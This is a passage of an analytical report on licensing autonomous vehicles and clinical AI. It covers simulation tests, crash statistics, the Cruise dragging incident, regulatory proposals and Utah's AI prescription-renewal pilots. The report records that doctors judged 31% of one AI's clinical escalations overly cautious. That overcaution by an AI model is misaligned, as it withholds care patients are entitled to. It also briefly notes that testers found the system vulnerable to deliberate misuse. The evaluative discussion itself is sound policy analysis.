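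After about 3,500 laps of the simulated town, the researchers estimated that Autoware would crash about three times per thousand miles, 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had thought to list. At one roundabout, Autoware got stuck after steering around a car that had edged into its path, but only when the two cars were in particular positions. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car that was facing a red light, because the software that predicts other cars' movements ignored traffic lights.

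The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are. They match the crash record of real drivers interacting with each other, but people may treat a driverless car differently, for example by cutting it off because they expect it to brake. The result also doesn't extend to night, snow or fast roads.

### Trust is a separate question

Mcity's supporters want the tests to establish safety and win over the public. Mcity (2019) described lack of trust as the main obstacle for automated vehicles after two fatal crashes. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) suggested that third-party certification, with vehicles approved in stages as drivers and pilots are, could improve trust and reduce the risk of injury. Liu and McGuire cite a survey in which only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them.

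Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar licensing routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. This is plausible because most passengers know what a driving test is, while few will ever read a hazard analysis.

It is much less clear that the trust would be deserved. According to the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), the American test for human drivers is largely symbolic. Almost all teenagers (97%) pass within two attempts, and about a third of newly licensed teenagers crash in their first year. People accept the licence anyway, so the test seems to be good at producing trust but not at identifying safe drivers. A version for machines could easily be the same.

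Suppose two companies' cars pass the same familiar test, but one is twice as safe as a human driver and the other is half as safe. The public would trust both cars more, which would save lives with the first car and cause more deaths with the second. That trust is valuable only if the test can distinguish between the two cars.

Liu's arguments for the test are in tension. In an interview reported by Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans*, he said that the test would keep poorly performing vehicles off the road. He also said that it should be easy for any company confident enough to deploy its cars on a large scale, and that passing would reduce resistance from cities. A test that every serious company passes easily can still exclude the worst vehicles, but it doesn't help a city choose among the rest. Liu accepts that no test could prevent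 all crashes.

### What a short drive leaves open

Critics of driving tests object that a short acceptance test cannot show that a car is safe, although a crash would show that it is unsafe. Half an hour of city driving covers perhaps ten miles. In the Mcity figures, Autoware's estimated crash rate is 1,000 times that of human drivers, yet at that rate it would complete a ten-mile drive without a crash 97% of the time. An examiner would probably not see a crash, but would mark Autoware down for other bad driving.

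The critics also point out that a human licence requires more than passing a test. In most American states a driver has to be about 16, so a 12-year-old who drives perfectly can't get a licence. Age stands in for maturity, which includes noticing that something is wrong, staying out of trouble and improvising in odd situations. A software version that is a few months old has no comparable qualification. The critics suggest that the authority should ask for evidence of rigorous engineering instead, before the car takes the test.

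Sixteen is not a very demanding standard of maturity, given how many new drivers crash, but even poor drivers have abilities that examiners never check. Li, Zhang and Kaloudi, in *Could We Issue Driving Licenses to Autonomous Vehicles?*, favour licensing cars somewhat as we license taxi drivers, with checks on training, sensors and malicious code. They observe that a person whose car takes longer than usual to stop will realise that the road is slippery and slow down. A driving test for autonomous cars would also have to check for this ability.

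#### How many miles would be enough?

If ten miles is too short, a developer could drive further. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to go. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using the same zero-failure bound as for exam questions, a fleet needs

3 / (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

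The figure depends on debatable choices. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes use for components, about 64 million miles would be enough. The human death rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile, and leaving them out would lower the benchmark and increase the distance required. A real fleet will also have some fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

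Less serious events are much easier to study because they are more common. Police and other records showed 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would demonstrate a rate no higher than theirs. A developer can drive that far before selling rides, but the authority has to decide before the evidence on deaths exists.

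London and Danks (2018) argue in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that a claim of two million accident-free miles is relatively uninformative without details of where and in what conditions the cars drove. A fleet could drive most of its miles on the same quiet streets.

### Licences that widen with the evidence

Since neither a short test nor any practical mileage can show that a car is safe everywhere, an authority could permit it to drive only in some places. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advises the US Department of Defense, develops this idea for military drones and other autonomous systems. It proposes that an authority should license a system for particular missions in particular conditions, and extend the licence as evidence accumulates.

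One example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds push it off its path and make it misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. A licensing authority might first approve it for light winds over flat ground. The next licences could cover heavier winds or obstacles, but not both, and the drone would get permission for general use only later.

The middle step matters because a system that can handle wind and obstacles separately may still fail when it faces both at once. Each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, so eight conditions produce 256. The authority therefore has to judge which conditions interact and which it can test separately.

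Each licence is based on a set of "dependability cases". A dependability case consists of a claim, such as "the drone will not crash into obstacles", the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The evidence can include development records, mathematical proofs, test results and the system's history in similar conditions. This process is closer to certification than to an exam, although the result is called a licence.

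Tate and colleagues also want testers to find out why a system behaved as it did. A drone that hits a tree may have failed to see it, failed to recognise it as a tree, planned a bad path around it, or hit it to avoid something worse. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, argues that an authority can be confident about untested situations only if the system consistently acts for the right reasons. Checking those reasons would answer much of the objection to exams, but it requires a system whose intermediate steps testers can read, such as an autopilot with separate modules for detecting objects and planning a path. Nobody can reliably extract reasons from one large neural network that turns camera images directly into steering.

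The approach also takes a lot of work to maintain. A change in requirements or design can undermine the arguments behind existing licences, and a system that keeps learning needs periodic recertification. Tate and colleagues suggest that testing such systems may never end, and acknowledge that nobody has worked out how much evidence should be enough.

London and Danks recommend something similar for cars, modelled on the approval of new drugs. Developers would begin with simulations and closed tracks to find out where the car fails. They would then move to monitored driving on real roads, starting in ideal conditions, and finally measure the car's reliability over an adequate period. Approval would cover the car only for its intended use, so a delivery truck approved to run between an airport and a few depots would need new evidence before it could deliver to any address in the city, even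 if its hardware and software stayed the same.

One problem with limited licences is that something has to keep the car within the limits. A driver decides whether a road is suitable for cruise control, but an autonomous car has to judge the conditions itself. A licence that excludes snow is therefore useful only if the car can tell that it is snowing and stop somewhere safe. London and Danks doubt that anyone can write a conventional performance standard for recognising an open-ended range of situations.

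### Clearing an aircraft and qualifying a pilot

In aviation, an aircraft's approval has traditionally covered how it flies, while the pilot makes decisions such as whether to take off in bad weather. The University of Maryland thesis *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* examines what happens to this division in the US Navy when there is no pilot.

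The Navy issues a safety-of-flight clearance to certify that an aircraft can carry out its mission safely when flown by a qualified pilot. The clearance comes from an engineering process aimed at reducing risk. Qualifying the pilot is largely a matter of trust, because a commanding officer relies on the pilot's decisions when something unusual happens. The pilot is also ultimately responsible for the aircraft. Without a pilot, the aircraft no longer meets the condition for its clearance, and the commanding officer has nobody to trust to make those decisions.

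Civil pilots also need more than a single exam to qualify. An American private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flying, some with an instructor and some alone, before the practical test, in which an examiner asks questions on the ground and then flies with the candidate. By then, the instructor has watched the candidate make decisions for weeks. An autonomous system could easily fly for 40 hours, but those hours, like an exam pass, would be weaker evidence of competence than they are for a person.

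The thesis proposes relying on engineering rather than trust as far as possible. It breaks a pilot's task down into basic requirements, specifies an envelope within which the aircraft may act autonomously, and uses formal methods to develop a protocol for keeping it there. To replace one part of a pilot's judgement with something engineers can test, it also proposes a measure of when failing sensors leave the aircraft with too little information about its surroundings to make sound decisions.

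Flight data showed the limits of this approach. In controlled conditions, an autonomous system completed a task normally reserved for pilots, but it could not do so in unanticipated conditions that called for judgement. The same division exists for autonomous cars, which London and Danks note need approval both as vehicles and as drivers.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Bauranov recounts in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that the robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software didn't detect that she was trapped underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise then submitted a crash report that left out the dragging. The company lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General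 Motors eventually shut it down.

A driving test would almost certainly have missed this. Examiners don't stage collisions to see what the candidate does next, because we assume that a person who has just run someone over won't drive on to find a parking space. Mcity's tests, as Liu and colleagues describe them, would also have missed it, because the licensing test scores whether a collision occurs and the intelligence test restarts the lap after one. But Liu and colleagues include avoiding secondary incidents in their definition of safe behaviour, so they could add a test of what the car does after an impact.

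A safety case, the argument and evidence that a system is safe for a stated use, would have had a better chance of catching this problem. Engineers had designed the car to pull over, so a hazard analysis should have examined when doing so could hurt someone. Pulling over is dangerous whenever the car has hit a person and hasn't located them. A reviewer could then have demanded evidence that the car would always locate the person, or a rule that it stays put when it can't. But this works only if somebody thinks to ask when pulling over is dangerous, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that a long certification process can miss a dangerous function.

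Incident reporting could not have saved the first victim, but it could help prevent a second accident of the same kind. In this case, reporting failed at the first step because Cruise left out the most important fact, and it also did too little afterwards. Eight months later, a robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hooked a metal barrier and kept pushing it while trying to pull over, scraping five parked vehicles. According to Bauranov, federal records show that robotaxis have kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

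Bauranov, a consultant who previously researched aviation safety, compares this with the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. After that accident, airline pilots around the world had to train for high-altitude stalls, and Airbus replaced speed sensors on two families of aircraft. He wants the US road safety regulator to have a similar power. If one company's car behaved dangerously, the regulator could order every operator to test for that behaviour and fix it by a deadline, without prescribing how to write the software. All three methods are useful, but only shared reporting lets companies test for problems revealed by each other's accidents.

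### What regulators require

The United States has no national driving test for autonomous vehicles. Carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, which cover conventional equipment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can compel recalls. In December 2024 it proposed AV STEP, a programme for reviewing autonomous vehicles, but participation would be voluntary and, as The Hill's article notes, the programme would give no guidance on testing. One aim of NHTSA's April 2025 framework is to remove unnecessary regulatory barriers.

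A federal order requires companies to report crashes. Bauranov objected in summer 2026 that the order leaves out near misses, sensor failures and occasions when a remote operator has to take over. Tesla's incident summaries in the public database are redacted. NHTSA also lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, which probably made it harder to follow up on the reports.

States fill part of the gap. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, which somewhat resemble the stages of graduated licensing. Bauranov warns that states compete for companies by making their rules permissive, so the weakest rules effectively set the national minimum.

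Other countries involve outsiders before approval. Liu told Krisher in 2024 that Europe and China already put autonomous vehicles through basic third-party tests. UN Regulation No. 157 of 2020, the first binding international regulation on higher levels of automation, covers automated lane keeping. It combines track and road tests with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, so passing the track test isn't enough. In the United Kingdom, the safety principles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

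### What robotaxi crash data show

Waymo provides more than 95% of robotaxi rides in the United States, so most of the evidence concerns its cars. By February 2026 they had driven 200 million miles, with two deaths. Bauranov calls this somewhat better than the rate for human drivers, which was 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025.

Two deaths in 200 million miles is a rate of 1.0 per 100 million, but two events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.6, so Waymo's cars could be anywhere from nine times as safe as human drivers to three times as dangerous. A fleet with two deaths would need to drive about 580 million miles to show that its rate was no higher than Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. The count also doesn't show who was at fault.

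The evidence on injuries is much better. Liu and McGuire report that Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied liability claims from 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. At the rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would cause about 19 reported injuries over that distance. Claims aren't the same as reported injuries, but a 92% reduction is too large to be luck.

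Waymo's lower injury rate could still partly reflect how the comparison was made. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises studies that count only paid insurance claims or compare driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. A company that drives mainly on well-mapped city streets in good weather should have fewer injuries than the average driver, even if its software drives no better. Easier conditions seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people where they operate, but they are not evidence about other companies' cars.

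According to the same message, average rates can hide concentrated risks. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in the last school year that Bauranov covers. A driving test could include a stopped school bus, but a car that wrongly passes one bus in 500 would get through such a test 499 times out of 500. The mistakes would also hardly affect the fleet's injury rate until a car hit a child. An authority that required reports of traffic violations as well as crashes could spot the pattern and restrict the cars before that happened.

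## Licensing clinical AI as clinicians are licensed

American regulators treat medical software as a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it as a medical device, usually for one stated use, such as picking out high-risk lung lesions on a scan. By the end of 2025 the agency had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*.

A general language model doesn't fit this procedure because its developer can't list every use in advance. The same model can attempt almost any clinical task, such as reading a scan, suggesting a dose or counseling a patient. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) describes two further mismatches. Device review assumes that software stays much the same after approval, but developers keep updating these models. It also assumes a single manufacturer, but one company may build a model and others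 extend it.

Many of these products avoid the review because a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempted some low-risk software, including programs that support a doctor's decision without making the diagnosis. The makers of nearly all AI platforms for doctors now classify their products this way, according to the Medscape article *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026).

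### The proposed licence

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing such systems instead. Their closest human model is the nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who does some tasks alone and others under a doctor's supervision. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out how the parts would correspond:

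| Part of the licence | For a clinician | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Entry requirements | Accredited degree and national board exams | Technical validation of predefined competencies ("AI national board examinations") |
| Supervised practice | Clinical training, such as a residency | Supervised pilot in an accredited "implementation center" |
| Scope of practice | Approved services, patients and degree of autonomy | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
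| Local permission | Hospital grants privileges for particular procedures | Hospital's AI committee checks the system on site and can switch it off |
| Continuing review | Further education and periodic assessments | Yearly rerun of updated benchmarks, plus reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Medical board can fine, retrain, suspend or revoke | "Digital board" can impose probation, demand a patch, suspend or revoke |

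Passing the exam only admits a model to supervised practice. Without the exam, a bad model would still have to get through the pilot, a hospital committee and continuing review. The exam would mainly spare hospitals from piloting hopeless models, and the evidence suggests exams are good for that.

Supervised practice contributes much more, because the cases come from real patients and the system runs in the form the hospital will use. The licence's scope then limits what the authority has to take on trust. A model could get a licence to interpret images but not to prescribe, much as Tate and colleagues would first license a drone for light winds.

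A medical degree counts as evidence partly because accreditors inspect the school. In the first row of the table, the Medscape article compares a model's training to medical school, but nothing in the table requires anyone to inspect that training. An aviation authority would ask for development records and a hazard analysis at this stage, and a licensing board could do the same.

Suppose a licensed model starts missing drug interactions after an update. The digital board would receive the complaints, put the model on probation and require a patch or an extra safeguard. If that failed, it could revoke the licence and record the case in a public database. But revocation could be more disruptive than it is for a single doctor, because every hospital that depends on the model could lose it. A board may hesitate if those hospitals no longer have the staff to manage without the model.

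Liability would depend on the system's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk functions and for systems under a restricted licence. Developers would become liable when a system works more independently on lower-risk tasks. This makes clinicians liable where mistakes do most harm, even for mistakes they had little chance of noticing. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* criticises current American law for the same reason, and proposes that developers' liability increase as meaningful human review decreases.

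### Systems that work without a doctor

In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed licensing in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. They focus mainly on systems that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI that only helps existing doctors can't close a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors.

His example is a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialist exams. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. After that, it would get a one- or two-year licence for a defined job in that clinic, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone.

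Requiring a median score would exclude few leading models, because they already score far above the human average on these exams. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist quoted in the Medscape article, also objects to adapting doctors' exams for systems that work so differently from people. Bressman and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking for tests of predefined competencies, but those tests still have to be written.

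The two proposals also differ in what they license. In Dattani's summary of the earlier one, the developer gets a core licence for the base model, and hospitals decide how to use it. Bergman argues that the risk arises where a system is used. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that a vendor's good figures don't guarantee good results with another hospital's patients. Either scheme therefore needs local checks.

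Both teams want new federal powers. Bergman's team wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, and to make its certificates binding on the states. Bressman's team would prefer a federal digital board, but says the FDA, selected hospitals and state medical boards could instead share the work.

### Objections to licensing

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and raise three problems. First, somebody must assess how a model could cause harm before anyone uses it, which probably still requires a central regulator. Second, it is unclear who would answer for the model's mistakes. Third, medical boards know how to judge doctors but may not be able to develop the expertise to judge AI.

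Bressman and colleagues can meet the first point by keeping the FDA's pre-release review. Their liability rules address the second, but have the weakness already described. The third is harder because a board would need members who each understand both medicine and software, and a committee with one expert in each field doesn't automatically combine their knowledge.

Frequent updates also make licensing difficult. If a developer updates a model every month and the board retests it once a year, about eleven versions a year will reach patients untested by the board. Performance reports could reveal a decline between exams, and the board could require a new test after any major change. Bressman told Medscape that stronger oversight after release may be the most important part of the plan, and that this isn't the FDA's strength. Licensing suits a changing product better than a single review,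 provided the board licenses a specific version.

Other researchers would judge medical AI directly by patient outcomes. DAIC (2024), a cardiology magazine, reports on a proposal in JAMA to regulate it this way. The proposal's supporters accept that this would take a lot of work and may not be necessary for every use.

A trial of outcomes measures what matters to a hospital, but it can require a very large number of patients. For example, the seven-day death rate is roughly 3.2% for patients of the highest-scoring hospital doctors and 3.5% for patients of the lowest-scoring. A trial would need about 56,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and the developer might well have replaced the model by the time the results arrived. A licensing board could still make use of trials by randomising which clinics get the system during the supervised pilot,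 and by reserving the largest trials for the systems that could do the most harm.

Some critics object to the supervision itself. A JAMA opinion piece hosted on the website of the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures argues that once AI alone consistently beats doctors, doctors who correct it will make care worse. This could be true of some tasks, but an authority has to establish that the AI is better before acting on this argument. During a pilot, the doctor could decide before seeing the AI's answer, and independent reviewers could then judge both.

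### Bills in Congress and the states

The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would let an AI system prescribe drugs as a practitioner under federal drug law if the state involved authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill sets up no new federal programme, so it would be up to a state or the FDA to require supervised practice.

Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025. It had no cosponsors by April 2026, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*, and PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee.

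Several proposals for the states go further. ALEC's model bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) distinguishes informational from autonomous roles, and preventive from critical conditions. It also declares that rules must not protect the economic interests of human clinicians. That concern is reasonable, but clinicians with a financial interest can still be right that an AI system is dangerous.

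Other states are considering the opposite approach. *Governing AI in Mental Health* describes bills in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts that would require real-time professional supervision or continuous monitoring of AI mental health services.

Federal action in 2026 has mostly concerned related questions such as payment. In July, the agency that runs Medicare proposed a payment category called "Software as a Medical Service", which would cover tools such as programs that interpret heart tracings. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), federal payment experiments largely do not address who may deliver care and under what supervision.

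### Utah's prescription renewals

The closest thing to a licence in practice is a pilot in Utah, where Doctronic, a telehealth company, has used AI to process prescription renewals since January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state granted a legal waiver, agreeing not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to a contract. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) states that it isn't an endorsement or approval. Federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

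Patients confirm their identity and answer a chatbot's questions about their medicines and health. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and refers difficult cases to one of the company's doctors. It can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

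#### Evidence before launch

Doctronic's founders relied on a company study of urgent-care telehealth cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five cases and a compatible treatment plan in 99%. This is weak evidence about prescription renewals, because diagnosing a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a pill they have taken for six years.

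The state also required a safety plan, and several medical professionals, but not the state's medical board, reviewed the pilot and its drug list before launch. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had heard of the pilot only once the system was live. It argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment and asked the state to suspend the programme immediately.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every renewal.

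Two weeks later, though, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list and to require blood tests and doctor's visits for several other drugs. The memo describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it would require laboratory results before the system renews certain blood thinners. The first expert review evidently missed some problems that members of the medical and pharmacy boards noticed. An AI office needs access to that kind of expertise before launch.

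According to the memo, Doctronic's terms of service also denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The original agreement had preserved patients' legal remedies against the company, but the terms of service could have made those remedies nearly worthless.

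#### Human checks and results

The pilot has three phases. According to Healthesystems, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before a pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. In the third phase, they check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes looser oversight, with doctors already checking only 10% of cases in phase two, a sample that would miss most of the mistakes.

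Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's escalations for clinical reasons overly cautious.

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because a second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since begun an independent review.

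Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce needless escalations but could increase wrong approvals, and the published figures would no longer describe the system in use.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents in a status report after about three months. Doctronic's own analyses of disagreements between doctors and the AI rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A doctor still had to approve every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

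### Utah's newer pilots

Utah announced three more clinical pilots in October 2026:

| Company | What the AI does | Checks at the start | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions | Prescriber reviews each renewal first | Prescriber reviews afterwards |
| Nolla Health | Prescribes eight acne creams and gels | Doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients | Weekly review for the next 400 patients, then a monthly check of at least 10% |
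| Expect Fitness | Assigns diagnoses and drafts pelvic floor exercise plans | Physical therapist reviews each plan | Less review only with regulators' written approval |

The state seems to have learned from the dispute. August AI's pilot adds outside evaluators, better links to health records and a formula for deciding which drugs are too risky, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the medical board before approval and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. It is too early to compare these pilots' results with Doctronic's.

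Nolla does have explicit conditions for moving to the next phase. Holland & Knight report that its prescriptions must match the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, and that it must not miss any "hard stop", a case in which the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. Doctronic would fail the 95% condition based on its first reviews but pass based on its second, so the state should specify how to count agreement.

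The hard-stop condition may be a weak test because the 100 patients may include very few who don't qualify. If there are five and the system catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. The state could test this much better by adding a few hundred simulated patients who don't qualify.

### Renewing one prescription

A hypothetical patient has taken chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, for several years. During a hospital stay last month, a doctor stopped the drug because her sodium was dangerously low. The pharmacy database still lists her prescription as active. She didn't understand the change and asks the AI for a renewal without mentioning her hospital stay.

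An exam could show that the model knows what to do about low sodium. A typical question would describe a patient on chlorthalidone, give her sodium level and ask for the next step. Most leading models would probably answer correctly. But the question would supply the one fact the system needs to discover here, so a pass wouldn't show that the system would ask about recent hospital stays or notice a vague reply.

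A test against a specification could check the system's behaviour in detail. The specification might require the system never to change a dose, to refuse drugs that aren't on the list, and to escalate any patient who reports a hospital stay. Engineers could simulate thousands of patients and have a program check every decision. They could also put the fixed rules in conventional software so the language model couldn't override them.

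Utah's memo proposes one such requirement for this drug, a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. Testing the system can show that it follows this rule, but not that the rule is good enough. The system could follow the rule and still renew the drug based on a blood test from before the woman's hospital stay.

Supervised operation would expose the system to patients like her, whom no specification writer had imagined, but it would reveal the mistake only if the reviewing doctor had more information than the AI. A doctor who saw just the pharmacy record and her answers would probably approve the renewal too, and the pilot's results would show this as agreement.

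Utah's office considered making access to health records, or a free telehealth appointment, a condition of renewal. It recommended only encouraging patients to accept one of these, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without consulting a full health record, and that missed medication kills people too. Those are good reasons not to demand perfection, but the office conceded that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and a pharmacist may at least know the patient. Reviewers could obtain full hospital records for a random sample of consenting patients to see how often the extra information would change the renewal decision.

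Monitoring might reveal the mistake if the woman returned to hospital and someone connected her illness with the renewal. Doctronic must report harm it learns of, but it may never hear about a patient admitted elsewhere. Linking renewals to hospital admissions would help detect such cases.

Even then, rare harms would take time to appear. If one patient in 5,000 suffers serious harm, there is nearly a four in five chance that none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases will. If the system is then used for 100,000 patients, about 20 will suffer serious harm.
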